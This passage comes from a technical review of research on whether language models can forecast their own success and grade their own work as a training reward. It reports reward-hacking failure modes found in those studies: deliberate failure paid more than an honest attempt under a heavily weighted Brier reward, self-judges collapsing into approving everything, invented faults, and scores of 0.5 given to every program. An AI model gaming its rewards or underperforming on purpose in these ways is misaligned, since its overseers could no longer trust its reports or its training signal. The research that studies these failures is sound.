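Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the forecaster to search for bugs before giving a probability, instead of asking it whether the finished patch was correct. In one task, the software had to include a new identifier in its search results. The patch, a plausible one-line change, also failed. The ordinary reviewer had approved it and given it an 85% chance. The reviewer looking for bugs had noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the results anyway, and had given it 25%.

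Across all the tasks, the bug search lowered the average overestimate from 39 to 26 points for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Opus 4.5. It cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

When a model usually fails, any instruction that makes it more pessimistic will improve its calibration, even if the model has learned nothing new about its work. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts by 11 points for good patches and 12 points for bad ones, so the bug search did not help it tell them apart. A simple statistical rescaling of its ordinary forecasts gave much better calibration than the bug search. Gemini and Opus 4.5 lowered their forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones (by 18 points against 5, and 16 against 8). This suggests that they found real faults, but there were so few successes that the differences could be due to chance.

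### Do forecasts improve as the work goes on?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the model doing the task for a forecast after every action. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems, and allowed up to 70 actions per task. They expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with the tasks.

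Most of the models did not get better at judging how well they were doing as they worked through a task. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks, became much less so along the way. Only four got significantly better at ranking their successes above their failures between the first action and the end. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

In the early steps, the Claude Sonnet models got better at ranking tasks they would solve above tasks they would fail, because they quickly became confident on the ones they would solve. Their ranking then became worse than it was at the start, because their confidence also gradually rose on the tasks they would fail. An early forecast may therefore be more useful than a late one if the model tends to treat the amount of work it has done as a sign of success.

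The models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more confident as they worked, while Opus 4.5 became less confident in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The models and tasks were different, but the questions may also have mattered. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the task how likely it was to succeed. Kaddour and colleagues showed an unfinished attempt to a second copy of the model and told it to look for signs of confusion, among other things. If a change of wording can reverse the trend, a trainer could not safely treat a rise in stated confidence as a sign of progress.

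Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from their past results. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row and showed it how all its earlier ones had turned out. Each success paid $1 and each failure cost $1. They chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and kept making almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose.

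Sonnet 3.5 had been able to rank the tasks to some extent from the start, and it had not become better at this, but the ranking was useless while it accepted nearly every task. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their forecasts, so they lost money mainly because the forecasts were too high. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

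### Small and large models at a terminal

A more recent comparison suggests that stronger models are less overconfident, at least before they start a task. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested GLM-5.2, a leading open model, and two models with 9 billion parameters on tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, each overestimated by 2 or 3 points more.

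On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none. The smaller model's forecast was roughly right for a strong model but far too high for itself.

Suvarna and colleagues also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of its attempts on that set, so forecasting 72.8% for every task would have scored about 0.20. Even the best of the three models therefore did no better than a constant forecast that uses no information about individual tasks.

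The researchers tested whether models could recognise a success afterwards, but did not ask for forecasts during the work. Each model rated 32 finished attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task, and the researchers checked whether the attempt it rated highest had succeeded. On the easier set, a random choice would be right 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge 85.0%. Qwen3.5-9B was right 54.2% of the time about its own attempts, and GLM-5.2 was right 64.6% of the time about the same attempts. Both models were better than chance at telling good attempts at one task from bad ones, but they could read the whole record, including error messages and any tests the agent had run.

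### Progress in a simulated house

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the judgements that credit assignment needs. It tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 household tasks in a simulator. Before each action, the model saw an image of the room and a list of visible objects. The model then reported which of the task's requirements it had met so far, whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a setback, and which requirements it would meet by the end. It also gave its confidence in each report.

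The simulator keeps an exact record of the state of the room, so the researchers could check every report. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding, so that models could not just assume their actions had worked.

The models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate as the work went on, which is more encouraging than the programming results. At the start, they predicted that they would meet almost every requirement, and they gradually lowered their forecasts towards the actual result. But their estimates of how much they had already done became less accurate, and in the last third of a run these were 11 to 22 points too high. Yang and colleagues suggest that early estimates are easy because nothing is finished yet, so a model that reports no progress is usually right. Later, it has to check which requirements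 it has met and whether they still hold.

The models recognised real progress fairly well, but they also reported progress after actions that changed nothing relevant to the task. One model, told to wash its face and eat some bread, picked up an eggplant and ate it. It reported progress after each action, with 99% and 96% confidence. Models also missed setbacks. When the simulator made one agent drop its bread, the model inferred from the agent's empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor.

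These mistakes also affected the forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and also changed its forecast, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by 30.6 points on average, while the accuracy of its forecasts fell by 27.3 points. In temporal-difference learning, a forecast that rises after a useless action would give that action positive credit.

The models' confidence helped separate correct reports from incorrect ones. For forecasts of the final result made during the work, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.81. These figures are not comparable with the 0.49 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues measured midway, because here a model that confidently and correctly predicts failure counts as right. Confidence was least informative for judgements of single actions, which a trainer would most like to have. The AUROC for these ranged from 0.53 to 0.83, and every model did worse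 on them than on judging its overall progress so far.

### Judging research

Research often has no list of requirements to check, and the evidence on the strongest models is indirect. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks taken from the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which the group grades by the standards it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models met the standard for an employee. This result is about the quality of the models' work, not their own judgement of it.

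A model that judges its own drafts may also favour them. Kaddour and colleagues cite *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that language models can prefer their own answers even when these are objectively worse. In a small test with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found no consistent self-preference. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points more likely to succeed than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 19 points more likely to succeed than its own. The forecasts were too high for every combination of judge and author, so favouring one's own work cannot be the main cause of overconfidence.

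*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a more favourable picture, although it measures decisions rather than forecasts. Sherburn gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result, and the model used that result to design the next experiment. Doing this well requires judging after each result whether a line of work is worth continuing.

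At least two experts attempted each task, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, reaching the same score with about 43% of the computation for experiments. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end favours the model. Overconfidence evidently does not prevent a model from choosing its next experiment well. This may be partly because each experiment returns a measured result, whereas a forecast halfway through a programming task requires the model to judge unfinished, untested work.

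### Paying for an honest forecast

So far, the models had no special training in forecasting their own success. Such training usually relies on the *Brier reward*, which Shan and colleagues used for their generative critic: 1 minus the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *Y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

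$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c - p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on what the model states, and it is smallest when *c* equals *p*. If the true chance is 0.25, stating 0.25 gives an average reward of 0.8125, while stating 0.75 gives 0.5625. A more obvious reward, 1 minus the absolute difference between *c* and *Y*, would teach the model to exaggerate its certainty, because stating 0 would give an average of 0.75 and stating 0.25 would give only 0.625.

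The Brier reward gives a model a strong incentive to learn its average success rate, but a much weaker incentive to learn anything more. Suppose half the tasks have a 0.45 chance of success and half have a 0.05 chance. A model that predicts 0.25 for every task receives an average reward of 0.8125. A model that predicts the correct chance for each task receives 0.8525, only 0.04 more. Improved calibration after such training may therefore mean only that the model has learned how often it fails overall.

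If the same model also does the task, giving the Brier reward too much weight can make deliberate failure more rewarding than an honest attempt. Suppose a success earns 1 point. If the Brier reward is added with a weight of 1, a model that honestly reports its chance of success *p* earns 1 + *p*² on average, so it always gains by improving its chances. With a weight of 3, an honest model that succeeds half the time earns 2.75 on average, while one that fails on purpose and predicts the failure with certainty earns 3.

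### Which tasks, or which attempts?

In 2025, Damani and colleagues used a Brier reward to train models' confidence in single answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied the same reward to every step of longer tasks. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from 2024, in three text-based environments: household chores in ALFWorld, puzzle games in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. At each step the model wrote its next action and its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

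In the first experiments, the model learned from recorded attempts by its untrained version. The table shows how well its confidence then separated steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. It also shows the AUROC of a simple formula that used only the number of steps taken and how much the model had written.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step count and length only | Trained, with their effect removed |
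|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training raised the AUROC in all three environments, but in two of them the simple formula did better than the trained model. The reason is that failed attempts tend to last longer. If successes usually finish within 10 steps and failures run on to step 50, any step after the tenth probably belongs to a failure. A good forecaster should take this into account, but it takes no judgement of the work to count steps. When Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that step count and length could explain, the trained model still did better than chance, while the untrained model was close to guessing. So training did add something, though less than the raw gains suggest. (Before training, the model's token probabilities predicted success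 better than its stated confidence did, so some of the information was already present inside it.)

A model can also get a high AUROC by predicting only how hard each task is. Suppose it makes ten attempts at each of two tasks, succeeding nine times at one and once at the other. If it gives a confidence of 0.9 throughout the easy task and 0.1 throughout the hard one, its AUROC over all the attempts is 0.90. But within each task, its confidence is the same for successes and failures, so the AUROC is 0.5. Such forecasts are useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person, but they add almost nothing to GRPO, which already accounts for difficulty by comparing each attempt with the average for the same task.

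Hathidara tested the two abilities separately by training the model on its own new attempts in ALFWorld, six per task. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward and looked mainly at the first three steps, where step count is no help.

| AUROC in the first three steps | Untrained | Trained, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts together | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
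| Between attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

The improvement over all attempts was statistically significant for every version, but there was no detectable improvement when comparing attempts at the same task. This resembles the VinePPO results, in which critics explained most of the variation in success rates but ranked the possible next steps poorly. However, the comparison within tasks could have missed a modest improvement, because it used only the 7 to 13 tasks that both the untrained and the trained model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

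The trained model mostly recognised hard tasks sooner. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Hathidara traces this to groups whose six attempts all have the same outcome. Such a group can teach the model how confident to be about the task, but it contains no contrast between a good attempt and a bad one.

Training improved calibration much more than ranking. The average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the model's average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of the steps in the untrained model's attempts came from successes, and much of the improvement in calibration came from learning to expect failure. The forecasts still became more useful, because the success rate among the 10% of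 early steps where the model was most confident rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The model solved about 20% of the tasks both before and after training.

In TextWorld, the model showed some sign of learning to judge individual attempts. After training on its own new attempts, its AUROC within tasks rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt. Hathidara could not show that the Brier reward caused the gain. Training also made the model state its confidence in the required format more often, and a comparison with a model trained only on the format could not separate the two effects.

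## Can a model's judgement of its own work serve as its training reward?

A *self-reward* is a training reward that comes from the judgements, votes or confidence of the model being trained. With a good enough self-reward, a model could train on problems that have no answer key, including problems nobody has solved. But models tend to overestimate their own success, and training on a self-reward makes a model do more of whatever it overrates. In experiments so far, self-rewards alone have worked only for some models and often only for a while. The more reliable systems train the model to judge its own work but check its judgements against program tests, human labels or a separately trained grader.

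### Grading, voting and confidence

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a language model grade its own responses. The model wrote several responses to each prompt and scored each one using grading instructions. The researchers then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one, and repeated the process with the improved model. They hoped its grading would improve along with its writing.

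Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, replaces grading with a vote among the model's own answers. The trainer has the model attempt a problem several times, treats the most common final answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that reached it and 0 to the rest. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the counting problem, and five arrive at the right answer, 320. The average reward is 5/8 = 0.625, so in the simplest version of GRPO the five get a credit of +0.375 and the other three get −0.625, the same credits they would have received from an answer key.

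Now suppose five attempts arrive at 280, two at 320, and one misreads the problem. The five wrong attempts each get +0.375, and the two right ones each get −0.625. With an answer key, the two right ones would each have got +0.75. The vote rewards whatever the model already tends to answer. If all eight attempts agree, every credit is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Even so, voting can produce large gains. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the share of MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right in most of its samples from 66.4% to 85.2%.

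Confidence rewards score each attempt without comparing its answer to others. One of them, *self-certainty*, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the attempt. The reward is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each point, and it falls as the probability spreads over more tokens. The reward takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces these probabilities as it writes. It relies on the assumption that the probabilities are more spread out when the model is wrong.

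### Is checking easier than solving?

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, while checking a completed one takes a minute or two. The counting problem also has a quick check. Someone who subtracted both groups and got 280 can try the same method on the numbers from 1 to 15. It gives 15 − 5 − 3 = 7, but listing the numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 (1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14) gives 8. The checker therefore learns that the method is wrong without solving the original problem.

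Self-grading relies on this kind of gap. If a model can recognise a mistake it still often makes, its judgements contain information that its attempts do not use, and training can transfer that information to its attempts. But if the model approves of 280 for the same reason it wrote 280, the reward will strengthen the mistake. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls this problem circularity. It cites evidence that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and notes that a model cannot find an error by reflection if it lacks the necessary knowledge.

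Models also do not automatically use their ability to check work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write a proof and then assess it in the same response. The model tended to call its proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. The Chinese company Meituan observed something similar while training a 560-billion-parameter model. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that advanced reasoning models write good solutions but often cannot reliably tell whether those solutions are correct. The same report calls checking the easier task. Both statements can be true if checking is easier to learn but models have had little training in it.

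The form of the question also matters, because a model may be able to tell which of two programs is better even when it can't score each one reliably on its own. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models score their own programs from 1 to 10. On one problem, a model wrote 16 programs, of which 4 were correct, and gave 12 of them a 10 when scoring them one at a time. The one it selected was too slow to pass the tests. When the model scored two programs side by side, it identified the difference in speed and picked a correct one.

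### When the judge learns to approve everything

Suppose a judge approves 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, and half of a policy's responses are good. The average reward is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If training makes 60% of the responses good, the average rises to 0.62. But if only half are still good and the judge starts approving 60% of the bad ones, the average rises to 0.75. A judge that approves everything gives an average reward of 1.

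Training can change how lenient a judge is when the judge and the policy are the same network, but not when the judge is a separate, fixed model. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls the result *always-yes collapse*. Its prompts contain several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". Another language model turned each prompt into a checklist, and the judge answered yes or no for each item. A response with two yeses out of three received a reward of 2/3. To measure how well the responses actually met requirements, Dash and colleagues used IFEval, a test whose requirements a program can check exactly.

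The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, scored 73.9% before training. When it judged its own responses without safeguards, its score fell to 55.1% in 400 updates.

They give two reasons for the collapse. The judge and the policy have the same biases, so the responses the model produces most easily may also be the ones it most overrates. And because the judge and the policy share weights, an update can raise the reward equally well by making the model write better or by making it approve more, and nothing in ordinary training favours the better writing.

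Another of their experiments helps separate the two causes. They used a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge, so that training could not make it more lenient. After 200 updates the policy scored 73.8%, almost the same as before. Fixing the judge prevented the collapse, but the policy could evidently learn little from this judge. When GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model, judged with the same checklists, the policy scored 82.4% after 200 updates.

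Dash and colleagues' remedy combines several measures. The model judges each checklist item several times to reduce noise. It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, which give it a standard independent of its own preferences. This training also uses a store of the model's recent responses, labelled from items on which its judgements mostly agreed, so that it practises on text similar to what it currently writes. Finally, a penalty makes the model less likely to answer yes on selected items from responses that did not pass every requirement.

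After 100 updates, labelled examples, three judgements per item and a strong penalty brought the score to 74.8%. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.6%, adding the recent responses to 76.3%, and using eight judgements per item to 77.0%. So the remedy turned a large loss into a gain of three points. But external judges produced a gain of 10 to 11 points after 500 updates, and the remedy depends on labels that did not come from the model.

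Joint training can be unstable even when the reward model is a separate network. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies reward models that learn alongside the policy. Early in training, the reward model gives the policy noisy rewards and the policy gives the reward model poor data to learn from, so each slows the other's learning.

### Votes and confidence in longer training

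Rewards based on votes or confidence can also collapse, though not because a judge becomes lenient, since they don't use one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Qwen and Llama models, using up to 1,024 training problems.

Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting tested. Voting gave a lasting improvement only for Qwen2.5-Math on mathematics and science problems, and that model had a trillion tokens of extra mathematical training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a time, then collapsed after 500 updates. It converged on a single output because a model can always reach perfect agreement by giving the same answer every time.

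The researchers also looked for what predicted a model's success. Whether the reasoning in its right answers supported those answers was a better predictor than how varied its attempts were. The Llama models produced more varied attempts than the Qwen models but learned less. They quickly reached high training rewards on mathematics with reasoning that often did not justify the answer, which suggests that they had memorised answers to the training problems.

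To test this, Rahman and colleagues prepared the base version of Llama3.2-3B in different ways before reinforcement learning. Training it on 43,500 worked solutions with all the reasoning written out allowed it to learn from votes. The gains were much larger if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not work, even when the model had been trained on the mathematical text. How well a model can learn from its own votes therefore depends a good deal on what it learned earlier from mathematics written by others.

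### Why a wrong vote can still help

Majority voting works better as a reward than one would expect, given that the vote on any single problem can only return the answer the model already favours. Yet after TTRL training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy with a single attempt was higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training, so it had learned something that was not in its votes on individual problems.

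Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch. One update combines the credits from many problems and changes weights that all of them share. With 64 to 128 problems per update, more than 99% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from attempts at other problems. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. The researchers calculated that an update based on votes would still make the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

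This works as long as the errors in the votes have little in common. Think of each problem's contribution to the update as an arrow. If many arrows share even a small component in one direction, that component grows in proportion to their number, while arrows in unrelated directions mostly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root. For *B* arrows of typical length *s* and average pairwise alignment ρ, the length of the sum is

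$$s\sqrt{B\left(1+(B-1)\rho\right)}$$

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the correct contributions had an average alignment of about 0.022 on problems where the majority was right. This means they share a component of about 0.15 of each contribution's length, which adds up to about 38 lengths over 256 problems. If 64 of the problems have wrong votes, unrelated errors would add up to only about 8 lengths, while errors that all pointed the same way would add up to 64 and outweigh the correct signal. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of real votes were about as unrelated as those of a random reward.

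They then compared the updates that different rewards would produce from the same attempts. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training. After random noise is removed, an agreement of 1 means the reward moves the model in the same direction as an answer key would, and a negative figure means it moves the model away from that direction. Figures slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

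| Reward | Attempts with the wrong reward | Agreement with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key, with some rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key, with as many flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer key, with more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.902 |

Random errors in a fifth of the rewards did not harm the direction of the update, but the same number of errors with a common pattern nearly ruined it. Errors in self-certainty also have a pattern, because self-certainty is higher for confident writing on every problem. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that confidence rewards collapsed even where votes worked, although a figure of 0.90 at the start of training would not by itself suggest a collapse.

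The explanation holds more clearly for individual updates than for a whole run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates, once with votes and once with the answer key. On MATH-500, training with votes improved single-attempt accuracy by about 90% as much as training with the answer key. But the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with the answer key. Voting mainly taught the model to give its most common answer more consistently. The errors in successive updates were also slightly more alike than expected by chance, so they may matter more in longer runs.

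### Preventing collapse is different from correcting the majority

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses what happens when a model trains repeatedly on the same problem. In a simplified version of the vote, each answer earns a reward equal to its current probability. Suppose the model answers 280 with probability 0.5, 320 with probability 0.3, and 270 with probability 0.2. The average reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Only 280 earns more than the average, so it becomes more common and the others become rarer. The analysis shows that the model almost always ends up giving the answer that was most common at the start.

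A trainer can prevent this by giving rare answers a bonus. Hwang and Hwang add *c* × log(*G*/*N*) to an attempt's reward, where *G* is the number of attempts and *N* is how many of them reached the same answer. Near collapse, a typical group of eight has seven attempts with the leading answer and one with a different answer. The leading answer earns 1 + *c* log(8/7), and the rare one earns *c* log 8. The rare answer comes out ahead if

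$$c > \frac{1}{\log 7} \approx 0.514$$

With a smaller bonus, the model continues to collapse. Many versions of GRPO divide the credits by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.33 here, so the leading answer's advantage becomes three times as large. If the trainer adds the bonus after this division, the bonus also has to be about three times as large to prevent the collapse.

Hwang and Hwang tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the most common starting answer was wrong on half of them. They counted how many problems ended with at least 95% of the model's answers the same, excluding those where the model was nearly unanimous from the start. Without a bonus, this happened on 66% to 79% of the problems by update 200, compared with at most 2% when *c* = 0.6 was used inside the reward.

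| | One attempt right | At least one of 32 right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | not given |
| Votes only | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| Votes with a bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% |

The bonus kept more right answers among the model's attempts, but it removed almost all of the improvement in single attempts. It also cannot correct a wrong majority. In the simplified model, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes which answer is most likely. To promote 320 over 280, the trainer needs information that distinguishes them, such as a verifier's judgement. A process reward model was right on 60.3% of the problems when it chose among 32 attempts from the untrained model. Training lowered this to 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it.

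These results look less encouraging than Wilson and colleagues', but the models were trained differently. Hwang and Hwang's model went through its 128 problems about 25 times, while Wilson and colleagues' run ended before the model could have gone through its 29,000 problems once. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when a model keeps returning to the same problems, because errors then have time to accumulate. A trainer who relies on votes should therefore use many different problems. The votes should also come from the current policy, because Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the untrained model, though almost as accurate, gave far less of the improvement that an answer key would.

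### A proof writer that gets credit for admitting mistakes

Voting helps little with mathematical proofs, because two correct proofs may share almost no text. DeepSeekMath-V2 instead trains a verifier on expert judgements, then uses it to train a model both to write proofs and to assess the proofs it writes.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems and had mathematicians score a sample of a model's proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier to describe a proof's faults and score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's.

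Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 gets full credit even if it invents the faults it describes. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, again on expert scores, to check whether the faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores remained as accurate as before.

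The proof writer then has to produce a proof and an assessment of it in the same format. If the verifier gives the proof a score *s*, the writer gives it *s′*, and the meta-verifier gives the writer's assessment a quality score *m*, the reward for a properly formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,(1 - |s' - s|)$$

The table shows the reward when the written assessment gets full marks for quality (*m* = 1).

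| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model earns 0.24 for admitting that a failed proof is wrong and nothing for claiming that it is right. When a model gets credit for honest forecasts, it can sometimes earn more reward by failing on purpose than by trying. The weights avoid this problem because a deliberate failure earns at most 0.24, and a model that tries, then gives its proof a 0 because it is unsure, earns at least as much. The model can best increase its reward further by finding and repairing the faults in a proof before submitting it.

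The reward for the writer's proof comes from the verifier, never from the writer's own score, so the writer cannot raise it by judging itself more leniently. The researchers train the verifier first and then use it to train the writer. But each new writer starts as a copy of the verifier, and each later verifier starts from a model that can both write and verify proofs, so the two may share blind spots.

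As the proofs became harder to assess, the researchers automated the labelling too. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. Otherwise the researchers discard the proof or ask an expert. This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks.

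The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, because for each problem the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The model also seems to have learned to assess itself. When it attempted a problem 32 times and chose the proof it had scored highest, the verifier scored that proof considerably higher than the average attempt. Shao and colleagues did not train a version without the credit for self-assessment, so it is unclear how much that credit contributed.

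### Judging as a second task

In V1, Singh and colleagues use real tests to reward a 4-billion-parameter model both for writing programs and for judging them. The model writes programs, and the tests show which are correct. It then compares pairs of its programs and gives each program a score between 0 and 1. A score earns a reward only if it is within 0.2 of the test result, and closer scores earn more.

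The researchers added this limit because without it, the model learned to give every program a score of 0.5, which earns half marks without any judgement. The model could also earn a high reward by comparing two incorrect programs and recognising that both were wrong. Training could then lead it to write empty or obviously broken programs, since these are the easiest to judge. To prevent this, the researchers included at least one correct program in every training pair.

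Each problem had a budget of eight responses. Ordinary reinforcement learning used all eight to write programs, while V1 used four to write programs and four to compare programs. V1 still solved more problems with a single attempt, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of the LiveCodeBench programming test and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Practice in judging therefore improved the model's programming. V1 did worse when it practised judging programs from the untrained model instead of the current policy.

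*Critique-Coder* (2025) found a similar benefit from mixing the two tasks. A 4B model rewarded for correct critiques as well as correct solutions scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training only on critiques did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Meituan uses self-judgement only when its LongCat model's progress stalls. The trainer then adds a phase in which the model judges its own recent attempts, with an emphasis on difficult cases. How much these judgements count depends on the quality of the attempts, which is meant to discourage the model from finding shortcuts. Meituan reports that this phase made training faster and improved the model's solutions, but gives no separate figures for its effect.

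### Making a critique last

A critique can also help without serving as a reward. If someone tells a model that it subtracted the multiples of 15 twice, it may correct its answer to 320. But the advice is only in the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may write 280 again if it gets the same problem later without the advice.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, point out that a model which succeeds with a critique and fails without it has not absorbed the advice, and that a critic which never trains cannot improve its feedback. Their method uses reinforcement learning to build the guidance from self-critique into the model. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related procedure. The model makes an attempt, gets feedback from the environment, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again with the reflection available. The trainer rewards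 both attempts and the reflection according to the results, and trains the model to reproduce its successful behaviour without the reflection.

The reward for a critique can depend on whether it leads to a better answer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi and colleagues (2026) train a critic in two stages. The first uses fixed rules to reward the critic for telling right answers from wrong ones. The second rewards it for how much its feedback improves the revised answer, with an extra term in the training that keeps it from losing the ability it learned in the first. With Qwen2.5-7B, this improved results by 9.0% on tasks like those in training and by 5.7% on others.

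### Judging unfinished work

Nearly all of these methods judge a finished answer. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier describes individual faults but gives the whole proof a single score. Self-certainty can be computed at every token, though trainers usually average it over the whole attempt. Scoring each prefix of an answer would show the learner which step to change, but it would also introduce errors of self-judgement into the rewards for individual steps.

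With votes, the trainer would have to sample continuations from each prefix and count how many reach the majority answer. Suppose 5 of 8 attempts at the counting problem end in 280, so 280 becomes the target. After the wrong subtraction, 7 of 8 continuations might reach 280, and that step would get a credit of +0.25. If the model then noticed that it had subtracted some numbers twice, perhaps only 1 in 8 continuations would still end in 280. The step where the model found its mistake would therefore get the largest penalty, −0.75.

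A model could instead forecast its chance of success after every step, and the trainer could credit each step with the change in the forecast. If the attempt ends with a real outcome, mistaken forecasts only move credit from one step to another, as with a critic. If it ends with the model's own verdict, the total credit depends only on the model's judgements, and the model can raise it by finishing with a wrong answer that it approves of. Samuel's checkers program had the same weakness, since no game result ever corrected its score for a final position. It is therefore much safer to use a model's judgements of its partial work alongside real outcomes than in place of them.

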